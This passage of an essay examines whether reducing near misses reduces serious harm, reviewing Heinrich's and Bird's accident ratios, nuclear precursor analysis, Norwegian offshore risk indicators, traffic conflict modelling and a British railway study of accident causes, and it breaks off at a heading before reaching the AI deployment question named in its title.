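# Does reducing near misses reduce serious harm? The evidence from industrial safety and its bearing on AI deployment

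## The claim and its origin in Heinrich's triangle

In industrial safety, a near miss is an unplanned event that caused no harm but could have done so under slightly different circumstances. Mines, factories, railways and airlines collect near-miss reports, and many people who run their safety programmes assume that if near misses become rarer, deaths and disasters will too. The assumption goes back to Herbert William Heinrich, an engineer at the Travelers insurance company, who published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. Heinrich drew what people now call the safety triangle, with many harmless accidents at the bottom, fewer minor injuries above them, and a single major injury at the top. People who run AI systems and see the number of logged harmless failures fall have to decide whether the triangle applies to those systems too.

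A crane in a yard lifts bundles of steel. One morning a bundle slips out of its sling, the loop of chain or webbing that holds it under the hook, and lands on empty ground. It hits nobody, so it is a near miss. If someone had been walking two metres to the left, the same slip could have caused serious harm, which includes death, permanent disability and major accidents such as explosions. The yard's exposure is the amount of activity in which such an event could occur, in this case the number of lifts the crane makes in a month. A hazard class is a group of events with the same source of danger and the same route to harm. Heavy loads that fall where people walk form one class, and a forklift that nearly reverses into a pedestrian belongs to another. A safeguard is anything that stops an event from becoming harm, such as a fence that keeps people out from under the hook, a rule against walking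 there, or a shout that makes someone jump clear.

The report count is the number of near misses that people report. If three bundles fall in March and the crew reports one of these near misses, the report count is one. The report count can rise while the actual number of near misses falls, or fall while the actual number rises.

### What Heinrich counted

Heinrich wanted employers to care about more than injuries. He argued that the incidental costs of accidents, such as lost time and damaged property, were four times the compensation and medical bills. He also widened the word "accident" to include any unplanned occurrence, which "need not necessarily produce an injury" (first edition, quoted in Wright, 2002, *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*). The fallen bundle is an accident under that definition, even though it fell on bare ground.

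Heinrich then estimated that in a group of 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major or lost-time injury. *Reviewing Heinrich* (Manuele, 2011) compares the four editions of his book, published from 1931 to 1959, and shows that "estimated" is his own word. The top tier of the triangle also includes less serious injuries than most people suppose. Heinrich counted an injury as major if it was reported to an insurer or a state compensation commissioner, and as minor if it was a scratch or bruise that needed only first aid. He added that most major injuries were not deaths, fractures or dismemberments. A worker who gashed a hand and filed a claim would therefore be in the same tier as one who was killed. Manuele thinks that nearly every recordable injury (one that US rules require an employer to record, generally because it needed more than first aid) would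 count as major. He describes a safety director who thought that one death and 30 cases involving days away from work in a year confirmed Heinrich's ratio, although all 31 cases belonged in the top tier.

Nobody can now reconstruct how Heinrich got his numbers. The first three editions mention only a "most interesting and absorbing study". The fourth edition, 28 years after the first, called it "a study of over 5,000 cases". His description of the 330 accidents also changed. A chart in the first edition gave them all the same cause. The second edition removed this and called them similar and of the same kind, and the third added that they involved the same person. The figures 300, 29 and 1 stayed the same throughout, and Heinrich mentioned no new data.

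Manuele doubts that the 5,000 cases could have yielded the ratio. If 300 of every 330 accidents caused no injury, more than 4,500 of the cases would have to be files on accidents that hurt nobody, and firms rarely opened files on those. Only about fifteen cases would be major injuries, so few that chance could move the number by several in either direction. Alternatively, the 5,000 may all have been injury cases, and Heinrich may have asked how often the same thing had happened to the same person before without hurting them. That would fit the wording of the later editions, but the 300 would then be an average based on people's memories.

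Later writers disagree even on the size of Heinrich's study. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, give about 50,000 incidents, but Wright links that figure to Heinrich's separate analysis of causes. The Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life* gives around 1,500 organisations. Heinrich used 75,000 cases (12,000 insurance claims and 63,000 plant records) for a different result, his claim that unsafe acts cause 88% of accidents.

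The records that might settle the matter have not been found. Manuele looked for them and asked Dan Petersen, who co-authored a fifth edition, but Petersen had had only the earlier editions to work from. A TU Delft poster on the history of safety science also notes that Heinrich did not disclose his sources. Rebbitt (2014), in *Pyramid Power*, concludes that no one has been able to verify the findings or categorically refute them. That seems right, and it is a problem for Heinrich's critics as well as his followers. Some critics have claimed too much. Busch (2019), in *Heinrich’s Local Rationality*, found more of Heinrich's writings than safety researchers had had before, and showed that recent authors credit him with claims his work does not support.

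### Bird's ratio and the ones that followed

The other famous set of numbers comes from Frank Bird, a safety manager who joined the Insurance Company of North America in 1968. There he led an analysis of 1,753,498 accidents reported by 297 companies. The companies spanned 21 industrial groups, and their 1.75 million employees worked more than 3 billion hours in the period studied. The analysis found a ratio of 1:10:30:600, meaning that for every serious or disabling injury there were ten minor injuries, 30 accidents with property damage only, and 600 incidents with neither injury nor visible damage. Germain and Clark (2007), two colleagues who recount the study in a tribute to Bird, do not explain how the companies learned of the 600 incidents. That figure is the least trustworthy of the four, because people have little reason to report an event that hurt nobody and broke nothing.

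Bird had found a different ratio in an earlier study, which he headed at Lukens Steel in Pennsylvania. It covered 90,000 incidents from 1959 to 1965 and found 100 minor injuries for each disabling one, ten times the proportion he would find at the insurer. Fletcher followed in 1972 with a study of 50 plants of one multinational company, and Britain's Health and Safety Executive later compared whole industries. Rebbitt reprints both sets of figures.

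| Figures | Top tier | Lesser injuries | Events without injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heinrich, 1931 | 1 major or lost-time injury | 29 | 300 |
| Bird, Lukens Steel, 1959–65 | 1 disabling injury | 100 | 500 (property damage) |
| Bird, Insurance Company of North America | 1 serious or disabling injury | 10 | 30 with damage, 600 without |
| Fletcher, 1972 | 1 major injury | 19 | 175 |
| UK food manufacture | 1 reportable injury | 5 | 48 |
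| UK construction | 1 reportable injury | 56 | 3,569 |
| UK oil production | 1 reportable injury | 4 | 126 |
| UK hospital | 1 reportable injury | 10 | 195 |

This spread is partly real and partly a result of different definitions. If the bundle of steel had crushed an empty van, Heinrich would have counted the accident among his 300 no-injury accidents, and Bird would have counted it among his 30 property-damage accidents rather than his 600. Rebbitt's drawing of Bird's pyramid labels those 30 "near misses", and the Open University describes versions of the triangle that add near misses as a separate layer below the no-injury accidents. A claim that near misses fell by half therefore means little unless it specifies which events were counted.

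Part of the spread is real, because kinds of work differ in how they injure people. Wright points out that railway maintenance workers tend to have either a near miss or a fatal accident, because a train that hits someone seldom causes only a minor injury. Manuele gives the example of a construction worker who backs into an unguarded floor opening on the tenth storey. Heinrich's ratio would implausibly give him ten chances in eleven of being unhurt.

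### Three claims in one picture

The triangle now stands for three separate claims. The ratio claim is that near misses, minor injuries and serious injuries occur in a stable proportion. The common cause hypothesis is that near misses and serious accidents have the same causes. The reduction claim is that reducing the true number of near misses reduces serious harm.

Heinrich himself moved between them within a few lines. In the 1931 passage that Wright reproduces, he wrote that the frequency of major injuries varies directly with that of no-injury accidents, because the main causes of no-injury accidents are on average "identical with the predominant causes of major injuries". Bird concluded that, with 630 damage-only or no-loss incidents for every serious injury, it was foolish to spend all one's effort on the serious injury. In a later textbook, he and Germain promised, in Rebbitt's summary,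 that reporting, investigating and preventing the small events would shrink the whole pyramid in proportion. In Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, Taubitz, global safety director at General Motors in the late 1980s, recalls a pervasive belief in the industry that driving minor injuries almost to zero would eliminate deaths. He and his colleagues had noticed that the exposures that killed people had nothing to do with sprains and strains.

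The crane yard example shows where the reasoning fails. Suppose 100 loads fall there every year. Ninety are light loads that drop a short way into an empty, fenced-off bay. The other ten are heavy bundles that fall across a walkway, and one in a hundred of those kills someone. Over a decade, the yard has about 1,000 near misses and, on average, one death. As long as the work stays the same, that ratio will hold over time, and if the yard doubles its lifting, near misses and deaths will both double, so a statistician would find a strong and stable association between them.

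Now the manager buys better hooks for the light loads, and 80 of the 90 light drops stop. Near misses fall by 80%, but the expected number of deaths doesn't change, because the heavy bundles still fall across the walkway. Fencing off the walkway instead would have prevented nearly all the deaths without reducing near misses. Inspecting the heavy slings, and so stopping half of the heavy drops, would have cut near misses by only 5% but expected deaths by half.

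A near miss injures nobody, so preventing one saves a life only when the same measure would also have prevented a drop that killed someone. That is true of dropping a heavy bundle, which is a high-potential near miss, meaning one that could credibly have killed or permanently disabled someone, but not of dropping a light load in the bay. The ratio was stable because the mix of light and heavy drops was stable, and the manager's purchase changed that mix.

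Wright comes close to this point when she distinguishes a stable ratio, which would let one predict serious injuries from minor events, from one that only describes what happened in some period. She is right that a promise of proportional reduction needs a stable ratio. But she also holds that a stable ratio implies a causal connection, and the yard is a counterexample, because its ratio was stable until somebody intervened. The promise requires a ratio that stays the same after an intervention, and past counts alone can't show that it will. Pooling data adds to the problem, because an average over 297 companies may not describe any one of them. Yorio and Moore observe that in most studies it is unclear whether the ratio should hold within a single workplace or only across many.

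The reduction claim also has stronger and weaker versions. The 1980 edition of Heinrich's book, which Petersen and Nestor Roos brought out eighteen years after his death, rejected the common cause hypothesis outright. One of its arguments was that over 40 years the US injury frequency rate had fallen by 80%, but the rate of deaths and permanent total disabilities by only 67%. Wright finds this an odd reason for pessimism, since both rates fell a long way, and adds that a ratio between frequency and severity is not evidence for or against common causes. The figures do count against a strictly proportional link. They are compatible with a looser one but don't establish it, since safer machinery could have lowered both rates separately, and they cover injuries, not near misses.

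### Four ways for the figure to fall

Suppose the yard logged 40 dropped loads last year and 20 this year. The hopeful explanation is that lifting became safer, because sounder slings or better-trained crews reduced the number of drops per thousand lifts. There would also be fewer drops if the crane made half as many lifts. Fewer people would then be at risk beneath the loads, but each lift would be as dangerous as before, and drops would return to their old level with the next big order.

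Less reporting can halve the figure without preventing any loads from falling. Crews may stop sending in forms because the last person who did so was blamed, or because earlier reports led to no action. The firm may also have narrowed its definition, for instance by no longer counting drops from under two metres. American mining law shows how such wording can affect which events are reported. Yorio and Moore list the events that a mine must report even if they injure no one, including hoisting equipment failure. That covers a load that falls because the hoist broke, but may not cover one that falls because a worker tied it badly.

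A careful manager can partly separate these explanations. Dividing the count by the number of lifts corrects for the change in activity, and re-sorting last year's reports under this year's definition corrects for the change in wording. A change in reporting is harder to correct for, because that requires a second count that doesn't depend on people being willing to file reports, such as one from camera footage or an observer's spot checks. Even then, a real fall in danger may have come entirely from the light loads.

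### What would test each claim

Testing the ratio claim requires counts at every level of severity, under fixed definitions, from the same workplaces over many years, and preferably for one hazard class at a time. Yorio and Moore took a step in this direction by linking incidents at each mine in one year to deaths at the same mine in the next, using data from more than 25,000 American mining establishments between 2000 and 2012. This design can show whether deaths tend to follow years with more small incidents, but not what would have happened if the mine had prevented those incidents.

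To test the common cause hypothesis, investigators would classify the causes of near misses and serious accidents from the same kind of work under one scheme, ideally without knowing how each event ended, and check whether the same causes appear in similar proportions. Wright's thesis does a version of this for British railways.

Only an intervention can test the reduction claim directly. Some workplaces would adopt a measure that lowers the true number of near misses, similar workplaces would not, and researchers would compare serious harm in the two groups. But serious harm is rare. If each yard averaged one death per decade, 100 yards without the measure would average ten deaths a year, and 100 yards where it halved the risk would average five. Chance alone produces a gap of that size fairly often. Over ten years, the same trial would give about 100 deaths against 50, which would be convincing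 if the yards had not changed for other reasons.

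## The arithmetic linking near misses to serious harm

In the crane yard, better hooks for the light loads cut near misses by 80% and saved nobody, because light loads and heavy bundles had very different chances of killing. The same sum works for any number of hazard classes. For each class, take the number of dangerous events in a year, n, and the chance that the remaining safeguards all fail and the event kills someone, p. Multiplying the two gives the expected deaths in that class, meaning the average over many years, and adding up the classes gives the expected deaths for the whole workplace:

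Expected deaths = n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + n₃p₃ + …

An invented warehouse has two hazard classes. In class A, small boxes fall off shelves 1,000 times a year, and each fall has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone. In class B, a forklift reverses across a walkway while the driver looks the other way. This happens 20 times a year, with a 1 in 200 chance of a death each time. On average, class A causes 0.01 deaths a year and class B causes 0.1. The total is 0.11, or about one death every nine years.

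| Measure | Events a year | Expected deaths a year | Change in events | Change in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,020 | 0.110 | – | – |
| Halve the falling boxes | 520 | 0.105 | −49% | −4.5% |
| Halve the forklift events | 1,010 | 0.060 | −1% | −45% |
| Halve the chance that a forklift event kills | 1,020 | 0.060 | none | −45% |

The last row could show the effect of fitting speed limiters to the forklifts. Drivers would still reverse without looking 20 times a year, so the number of near misses would barely change. It would rise slightly, because about once every twenty years an event that would have killed someone would be a near miss instead.

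The boxes make up 98% of the events but 9% of the expected deaths. A measure that removes some fraction of a class reduces total deaths by that fraction times the class's share of deaths, whatever its share of events. Deaths fall in proportion to near misses only if every class has the same p, or if the measure cuts every class by the same fraction. A general improvement in housekeeping or staffing might cut every class about equally. But a manager whose bonus depends on the total count has an incentive to start with the boxes, because work on the forklifts could lower the count by at most 2%.

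The number of logged events can fall while expected deaths rise. Suppose the warehouse halves the number of falling boxes by making staff stack them more carefully, and the forklift drivers then hurry to make up the lost time. If forklift events rise from 20 to 23 a year, the warehouse logs 49% fewer events overall, but its expected deaths rise by 9%.

### What goes into p

The 1 in 200 chance that a forklift event kills someone is a product of smaller chances. Suppose someone is standing in the forklift's path one time in ten, that person fails to jump clear one time in five, and the blow kills one time in four. Multiplying these gives 1 in 200. If the driver reversed towards an empty walkway, all three things still had to go wrong for someone to die. If a pedestrian was there and jumped clear, only the last two did, so the chance of a death was 1 in 20, ten times as high.

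Gnoni and Saleh (2017), in *Near-miss management systems and observability-in-depth*, describe this using the idea of an accident sequence, a chain of events that grows more dangerous until it ends in an accident. A precursor is an event that completes part of this chain. They treat a near miss as a precursor that almost completes it. They also describe conditions that have no effect until something else goes wrong, such as a broken emergency generator at a plant whose main power supply still works. Nobody would see a near miss at that plant, but the broken generator raises p for any power cut that follows.

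The safeguards' failure rates can be multiplied only if the safeguards fail independently. Two alarms that each fail one time in ten will both fail one time in 100 if their faults are unrelated. But if half of each alarm's failures come from a shared power supply, both will fail about one time in 20, which is about five times as often as multiplying the two rates would suggest.

Gnoni and Saleh accept a version of the common cause hypothesis and conclude that removing the causes of near misses helps prevent accidents. How much it helps depends, by the formula, on the p of the class in which those causes operate.

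But p is hard to estimate. The warehouse's forklifts kill someone once a decade on average, so there is about a 37% chance that a given decade passes without a death. A manager who has seen 200 forklift events and no deaths can't tell whether p is 1 in 200 or 1 in 2,000. Regulators and traffic researchers have developed ways to estimate p, or something close to it, without waiting for deaths.

### Nuclear plants: how close did this event come?

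The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates p for individual events at nuclear power plants. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme dates from 1979, the year of the accident at Three Mile Island. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) traces the idea to a review committee that asked in 1978 for precursors to get the same kind of analysis as hypothetical reactor accidents. The harm is core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and breaks down. It need not kill anyone, but it is a major accident and so counts as serious harm.

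Plant operators must report certain events and equipment failures to the NRC. Staff at Idaho National Laboratory review the 100 to 200 reports that arrive in a typical year and screen out about 85% of them. For the rest, an analyst may adjust a computer model of that particular plant to match the event. The model contains the combinations of equipment failures and human errors that would lead to core damage. The analyst gives the storm or shutdown that started the event a probability of 1, because it happened. Equipment that failed is counted as failed, while equipment that worked keeps its ordinary chance of failing, since it might have failed on another day. The model then gives the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance of core damage given that the event began. If a piece of safety equipment was out of order but was not needed during that time, the analyst calculates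 how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

The NRC generally classes an event as a precursor at a probability of 1 in a million, an "important" precursor at 1 in 10,000, and a "significant" precursor at 1 in 1,000. The most recent significant precursor dates from 2002, when the Davis-Besse plant had cracked nozzles and a damaged lid on its reactor vessel, along with possible faults in its emergency cooling. The analysts estimated the probability for that combination at 6 in 1,000.

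For an event that starts with a shutdown or a power loss, the lower threshold at a given plant can be higher than 1 in a million, so that routine shutdowns don't dominate the count. In March 2024 a main transformer at the Waterford plant caught fire, the reactor shut down and the fire brigade took 41 minutes to put out the flames. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) gives the probability of core damage as 6 in a million. Waterford's threshold was 18 in a million, so the fire isn't among the year's precursors.

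A storm in Iowa shows how the method works on a more serious event. On 10 August 2020, winds that may have peaked near 130 miles per hour damaged all six lines that supplied outside power to the Duane Arnold plant. The reactor shut down automatically and two diesel generators took over. Debris then clogged a strainer in the water system that cooled one of the generators, and operators had to route the water around the strainer. Outside power came back after about 25 hours, and the core was undamaged.

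*Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (Hunter, 2021) puts the conditional probability of core damage at 8 in 10,000. The most likely sequence, starting with the failure of both diesel generators, would also have required two high-pressure pumps that keep water over the fuel to fail and operators to be unable to restore power within 30 minutes. That sequence made up about 35% of the total probability.

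Hunter found that the probability would have been about ten times higher without the portable generators and pumps that the plant kept for emergencies. The equipment therefore cut p by about 90% but left n unchanged, because it doesn't affect how often storms occur. The size of this benefit was among the least certain parts of the analysis. Good reliability data for the portable equipment didn't exist, and early figures suggested that its generators failed to start three to ten times as often as the permanent ones. Hunter made the equipment three times as likely to fail as the standard model assumed, and named that multiplier as a key uncertainty.

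From 2015 to 2024 the NRC identified 74 precursors, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them carried about 65% of the total risk. Both were losses of outside power with a probability above 1 in 10,000, which means they were the events at Duane Arnold and at Waterford, which lost power during Hurricane Ida in 2021. Hunter (2022), in *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program 2021 Annual Report*, rated the Waterford event at 5 in 10,000. If the industry had prevented the other 72 precursors, the count would have fallen by 97% but the total risk by only about 35%, a more extreme mismatch than in the invented warehouse.

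The count of precursors and the NRC's risk index have also moved differently over time. Between 2012 and 2021, the rate of precursors fell far too steeply for chance to explain, while the index, which adds up the probabilities instead of counting the events, showed no significant trend. The risk may still have fallen, because a handful of large events drives the index and makes it so variable that a real fall of a third or a half could easily go unnoticed. But the falling count alone suggests a greater improvement in reactor safety than the index supports. Reduced reporting may also explain part of the fall in the count. According to Hunter's report for 2021, the programme was looking for other sources of data because plants were filing fewer reports of the kinds of failures they had reported in the past.

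The NRC's interpretation of its own figures has the same weakness. In the report for 2024, Hunter treats the lack of any significant increase as a sign that the industry's risk management and the agency's oversight are effective. But there were only two important precursors in ten years, so their underlying rate could double without producing a significant increase.

The probabilities are also nearly impossible to check against actual accidents. The Duane Arnold and Waterford figures together come to 13 in 10,000. If that is 65% of the total, all 74 precursors add up to roughly 2 in 1,000, or one core damage accident for every 500 decades like this one. The United States had no such accident in the period, but that is weak evidence for the estimate, because the chance of a decade without one would still have been about 80% if the true risk were 100 times higher.

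Analysts can check the parts of the model, such as how often diesel generators fail to start, but they must assume that it contains every important way in which the parts can combine. Any route to core damage that nobody has thought of gets a probability of zero. The programme's own description lists some gaps. Most of the plant models leave out fires and floods that start inside the plant, so analysts have to judge those by other means. Operators don't usually have to report the failure of a single train (one of several parallel sets of equipment that do the same job), so an analyst may miss that two faults overlapped.

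### Offshore oil and gas: weighting by lives at risk

Norway's offshore regulator, the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil), tracks many kinds of incident across dozens of installations. Its annual risk survey (RNNP, from the Norwegian) has data from 1996 onward. RNNP covers incidents that could become major accidents if several safeguards failed, such as gas leaks and well-control incidents, in which a crew temporarily loses control of the pressure in a well. It combines them in a total indicator, weighting each incident by the number of deaths it could be expected to cause, so a large gas leak raises the indicator more than a small one. The weight takes the place of p in the formula for expected deaths, but it also allows for an explosion that kills many people at once.

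The leaks in 2020 show how much difference the weights can make. Five leaks released more than 0.1 kilograms of oil or gas a second. Two were below 1 kilogram a second and three were between 1 and 10. With invented weights of 1 for each smaller leak and 10 for each larger one, the year scores 32. A year with five smaller leaks would have the same count but score 5.

The unweighted number of leaks above 0.1 kilograms a second fell from 43 in 2000 to five in 2020. Havtil's *Process for better risk management* reports that an industry project helped bring the number down to ten by 2007, but it rose to 16 in 2009 after the project ended. A new project began in 2011 and found that more than 60% of the leaks had occurred in connection with work on equipment that contained oil or gas, so the industry rewrote its guidance for that work. The formula gives the most reason to expect fewer deaths from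 this kind of reduction, which is within one hazard class and aimed at its main source. How many fewer depends on whether the large leaks fell as fast as the small ones.

The regulator set up RNNP partly because a simpler count had misled the industry. During the 1990s, oil companies tracked injuries that kept people off work, and by 2000 some had brought the number close to zero. Øyvind Lauridsen, who has worked on RNNP from the start, recalls that this "looked great on paper" but that the figures were easy to manipulate, and that serious injuries and deaths were far more common than they are now. RNNP instead counted serious injuries under a legal definition, and the rate fell from 2.3 per million working hours in 2000 to 0.6 in 2020.

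A weighted total has drawbacks too. Someone has to choose the weights, and major accidents are too rare to show whether the choice was right. If a platform installs better gas detectors, a leak of a given size becomes less likely to kill, so the old weight will overstate the danger, just as it will understate the danger if the detectors fall into disrepair. RNNP collects separate data on the condition of safeguards to try to detect such changes. A single total can also hide a rise in well incidents if leaks fall at the same time.

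Torleif Husebø, who has led the work on RNNP for 20 years, calls it a tool for following long-term trends and is wary of reading much into any one year. He says that RNNP "hasn't contributed in itself to reducing risk". His colleague Monica Ovesen points to gas blowouts at Snorre A in 2004, Gullfaks in 2010 and Troll in 2016, which had little in common, and says that no amount of analysis can predict when or how the next incident will occur. In its press release on the 2025 results, Havtil reported stable or improving trends in nearly all the main indicators. It also reported the death of a worker at the Mongstad onshore plant, but one death in a year is compatible with almost any trend in the underlying risk.

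### Roads: from close approaches to crashes

Traffic researchers have an advantage over nuclear and offshore analysts, because a camera at a junction can record thousands of close approaches and measure how close each one was. One common measure is time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither braked nor turned. A car 15 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres a second has a time to collision of 1.5 seconds, and a crash occurs when that time reaches zero. Another measure, post-encroachment time, is the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it.

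An older method, the traffic conflict technique, multiplies the number of close approaches by a fixed ratio of crashes to conflicts. This is the ratio claim applied to roads. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) explains how extreme value theory can estimate crashes without that ratio. Hydrologists use the theory to estimate, from recorded high water levels, the height of floods larger than any on record. In 2006, Songchitruksa and Tarko used it to estimate right-angle crashes at urban junctions from post-encroachment times, without accident records.

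There are two main versions, both of which *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023) describes. In the block maxima approach, researchers divide the recording into equal periods and keep only the most dangerous approach in each. In the peaks-over-threshold approach, they keep every approach that is closer than some limit. Suppose the limit is a time to collision of u seconds. They then fit a curve, called a generalised Pareto distribution, to the amounts by which the recorded approaches fall below u. The curve has a scale, σ, which describes how far below the limit the approaches typically go, and a shape, ξ, which describes how quickly the very close ones thin out. The chance that an approach below the limit ends in a crash is then

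(1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

which becomes e^(−u/σ) when ξ is zero. Multiplying this by the number of such approaches in a year gives the predicted number of crashes. This is n times p again, with p read off the curve.

A hypothetical junction shows how sensitive the result is. A camera records 200 approaches below 1.5 seconds in 100 hours of video, and the fitted σ is 0.15 seconds. If that rate held all year, there would be 17,520 such approaches.

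| Shape, ξ | Chance that a close approach is a crash | Predicted crashes a year |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.05 | about 1 in 1,050,000 | 0.017 |
| 0 | about 1 in 22,000 | 0.8 |
| 0.05 | about 1 in 3,300 | 5.3 |

With 200 data points, the standard error of ξ is about 0.07, so every row in the table fits the video reasonably well. The same 100 hours of video is consistent with five crashes a year, one crash in 60 years, or none ever. Halving the error takes four times as much video, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of approaches.

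Researchers also have to choose the limit. If they set it too high, ordinary driving fills the sample and distorts the fitted curve, and if they set it too low, they have too few cases to fit. *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation*, a 2025 paper, is devoted to this choice.

*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) reports that extreme value models have predicted crash frequency more accurately than regression models, citing Ali and colleagues (2023) and Wang and colleagues (2018). That is encouraging, but the more accurate models could still be wrong by a factor of three. The paper itself applies extreme value theory to close approaches in a computer simulation of traffic, so its predictions also depend on whether the simulated drivers behave like real ones.

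A few crashes can't test a prediction precisely. If a junction has had two crashes in five years, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one crash in 20 years to 1.4 a year. The table's prediction of 0.8 fits that record, but so would a prediction ten times lower. Researchers can get more crashes by pooling many junctions, but checking only whether a model ranks them correctly doesn't test the number of crashes it predicts. A model that predicted ten times too many crashes everywhere would still put the junctions in the correct order of danger. Researchers could use that ranking to decide which junction to rebuild first, but not to estimate how many lives the rebuilding would save. Even an accurate count of crashes has to be converted into a count of deaths, since most crashes kill nobody.

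All of this assumes that crashes continue the pattern of close approaches. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* requires the process to be smooth enough to extrapolate to levels that nobody has observed. The assumption is plausible for drivers who follow too closely and brake late, because a crash is then the same behaviour with slightly less room. It is much less plausible for a driver who has fallen asleep, who may have no close approaches all year and then hit a stationary lorry at full speed. If sleeping drivers cause many of the crashes at a site, a curve fitted to the tailgaters' close approaches will miss those crashes.

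Researchers can use the method to examine the reduction claim by filming a junction before and after a change to the road, fitting the curve each time, and checking whether p has changed along with n. Suppose a new warning sign at the invented junction halves the number of approaches below 1.5 seconds. With ξ at zero, the predicted crashes will also halve, provided that σ stays at 0.15 seconds. But if the sign mostly removes the milder cases, those that remain will be closer to a collision on average, and σ will rise. A rise from 0.15 to 0.161 seconds is enough to cancel the predicted reduction in crashes.

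## Comparing the causes of minor and serious events

In the invented warehouse, halving the number of falling boxes hardly changed the expected number of deaths, because the forklifts caused most of them. A measure is more effective at reducing deaths if it removes a cause that both hazard classes share. If a night shift that is two people short causes boxes to fall and drivers to reverse without looking, hiring two people may reduce both. But if the boxes fall because the shelves slope, and the drivers don't look because their mirrors are cracked, no single repair will help with both. Anyone who relies on the common cause hypothesis is assuming that the two classes usually share causes.

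To test whether minor and serious events have the same mix of causes, researchers take a set of incident reports and a list of possible causes, and mark ("code") each cause that contributed to each incident. A forklift incident might be coded for inattention, a cracked mirror, and the lack of a rule about reversing. The researchers add up the codes for all the near misses to get a profile, in which inattention might account for 40% of the codes and equipment for 10%. They then build a second profile from the serious accidents and check whether the two differ by more than chance would explain. Because the profiles are percentages, they can match even if near misses outnumber serious accidents by a thousand to one.

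### Counting accidents and comparing causes

When Wright reviewed the research in 2002, she concluded that nobody had yet properly compared the causes of minor and serious events. She judged that four of the eight studies in her table had confused how often accidents happen with why they happen. For example, Saloniemi and Oksanen found that the death rate in Finnish construction rose after building activity fell, and took this as a sign that fatal accidents have causes of their own. Wright objected that figures on deaths, employment and working hours don't show what caused any of the accidents.

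She is right that these are separate questions. Suppose missing guardrails cause every fall from a firm's scaffolds. If the firm lays thick matting under the scaffolds, deaths will drop while sprains continue, even though both have the same cause. Events with different causes can also rise together, as near misses and deaths did in the crane yard because the yard did more lifting.

Other researchers had looked at individual accidents. Lozada-Larsen and Laughery compared 6,435 minor and 408 major injuries at a Shell site in Texas and found that workers had been handling materials before 21% of the minor injuries and 26% of the major ones. They took the similarity as evidence of common causes. Wright objects that "handling materials" describes what the worker was doing but not why it went wrong. Salminen and colleagues came closer to recording causes by coding 14 factors in 20 fatal and 79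 non-fatal accidents in southern Finland. They found a significant difference between the two groups but didn't test which factors produced it. Their non-fatal group also included events that only had the potential to be serious.

Wright separates the cause of an accident from what makes it severe. A level-crossing collision may happen because a motorist races the train or the warning lights fail, while the number of deaths depends on the train's speed and how many passengers it carries. This is a reasonable way to define the hypothesis, but it limits what a positive result can mean. The train's speed affects p, the chance that an event kills someone, so two groups of events could have identical cause profiles and very different death tolls.

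### The British railway test

Wright then ran her own test, which she also published in an article with Tjerk van der Schaaf. All her data came from one British train company. Many of the near misses came from CIRAS, the Confidential Incident Reporting and Analysis System, which ScotRail had piloted in 1996. Drivers reported by form or telephone, and Wright interviewed each of them. She kept 106 of the 555 reports she received from the company over five years. She dropped 361 because they described continuing problems rather than particular events, and another 88 for reasons such as hearsay or the involvement of vandals and motorists.

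She added 88 investigations of trains that had passed a red signal and 46 formal inquiries into more serious incidents. Her coding scheme has 21 specific causes in four groups. Technical causes concern equipment. Proximal causes are what people on the spot did, such as losing concentration or breaking a rule. Intermediate causes include training and maintenance, and distal causes include written procedures, rostering and the company's culture. The percentages below are calculated from her averages for each group.

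| | Death or injury | Damage only | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 17 | 25 | 198 |
| of which from formal inquiries | 17 | 18 | 11 |
| of which from signal investigations | 0 | 7 | 81 |
| of which from CIRAS | 0 | 0 | 106 |
| Causes coded | 78 | 100 | 572 |
| Technical | 5% | 7% | 14% |
| Proximal | 58% | 58% | 55% |
| Intermediate | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Distal | 24% | 27% | 25% |

None of the four groups differed significantly between the three levels of severity. Three of the 21 specific causes did: poor training, poor procedures, and knowledge-based errors, which people make when they face an unfamiliar situation and have to work out what to do. Each made up a larger share of the causes of injury accidents than of near misses. Wright concludes that the results give the common cause hypothesis "qualified support".

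The main problem is that the injury accidents and near misses had been investigated very differently. Every injury accident had gone through a formal inquiry, at which a panel questioned witnesses and heard from experts, but only 11 of the 198 near misses had. After a driver passed a red signal, a manager usually interviewed him and wrote a short report that covered only human or technical causes. A driver who passed three red signals lost his driving duties, so drivers tended to say little, and some blamed the brakes or the rails.

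Wright tried to correct for this by comparing percentages instead of the number of causes per incident, which was 4.6 for injury accidents and 2.9 for near misses. That works if a deeper investigation finds proportionally more causes of every kind. But a panel that asks how the company is run will find poor training and poor procedures more often than a manager who asks only about the driver. The way the incidents were investigated could therefore have produced two of her three significant differences by itself.

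Finding no significant difference in the other causes is also weak evidence that they were equally common. Running many tests turns up some differences by chance, so Wright set a stricter significance threshold than the usual 5%. The differences in technical and intermediate causes would have passed the usual threshold but not hers. Even if a specific cause had made up 10% of the near-miss codes and 20% of the injury codes, her test would more often than not have missed the difference, because only 78 codes came from injury accidents.

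On the other hand, the test treats those 78 codes as separate observations, although they came from only 17 incidents. If several of them came from a single inquiry into a badly trained crew, the differences she did find are less certain than they look. She also did the coding herself, knowing how each incident had ended. Two other coders checked 14 incidents, agreeing on 29 codes and disagreeing on eight. The 17 accidents at the top mix deaths with injuries of unknown severity, so they are better evidence about injuries in general than about serious harm.

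So the test makes it unlikely that train drivers' near misses and injury accidents have two separate sets of causes, but it doesn't show whether each cause accounts for the same proportion of both.

### Manuele's case against the hypothesis

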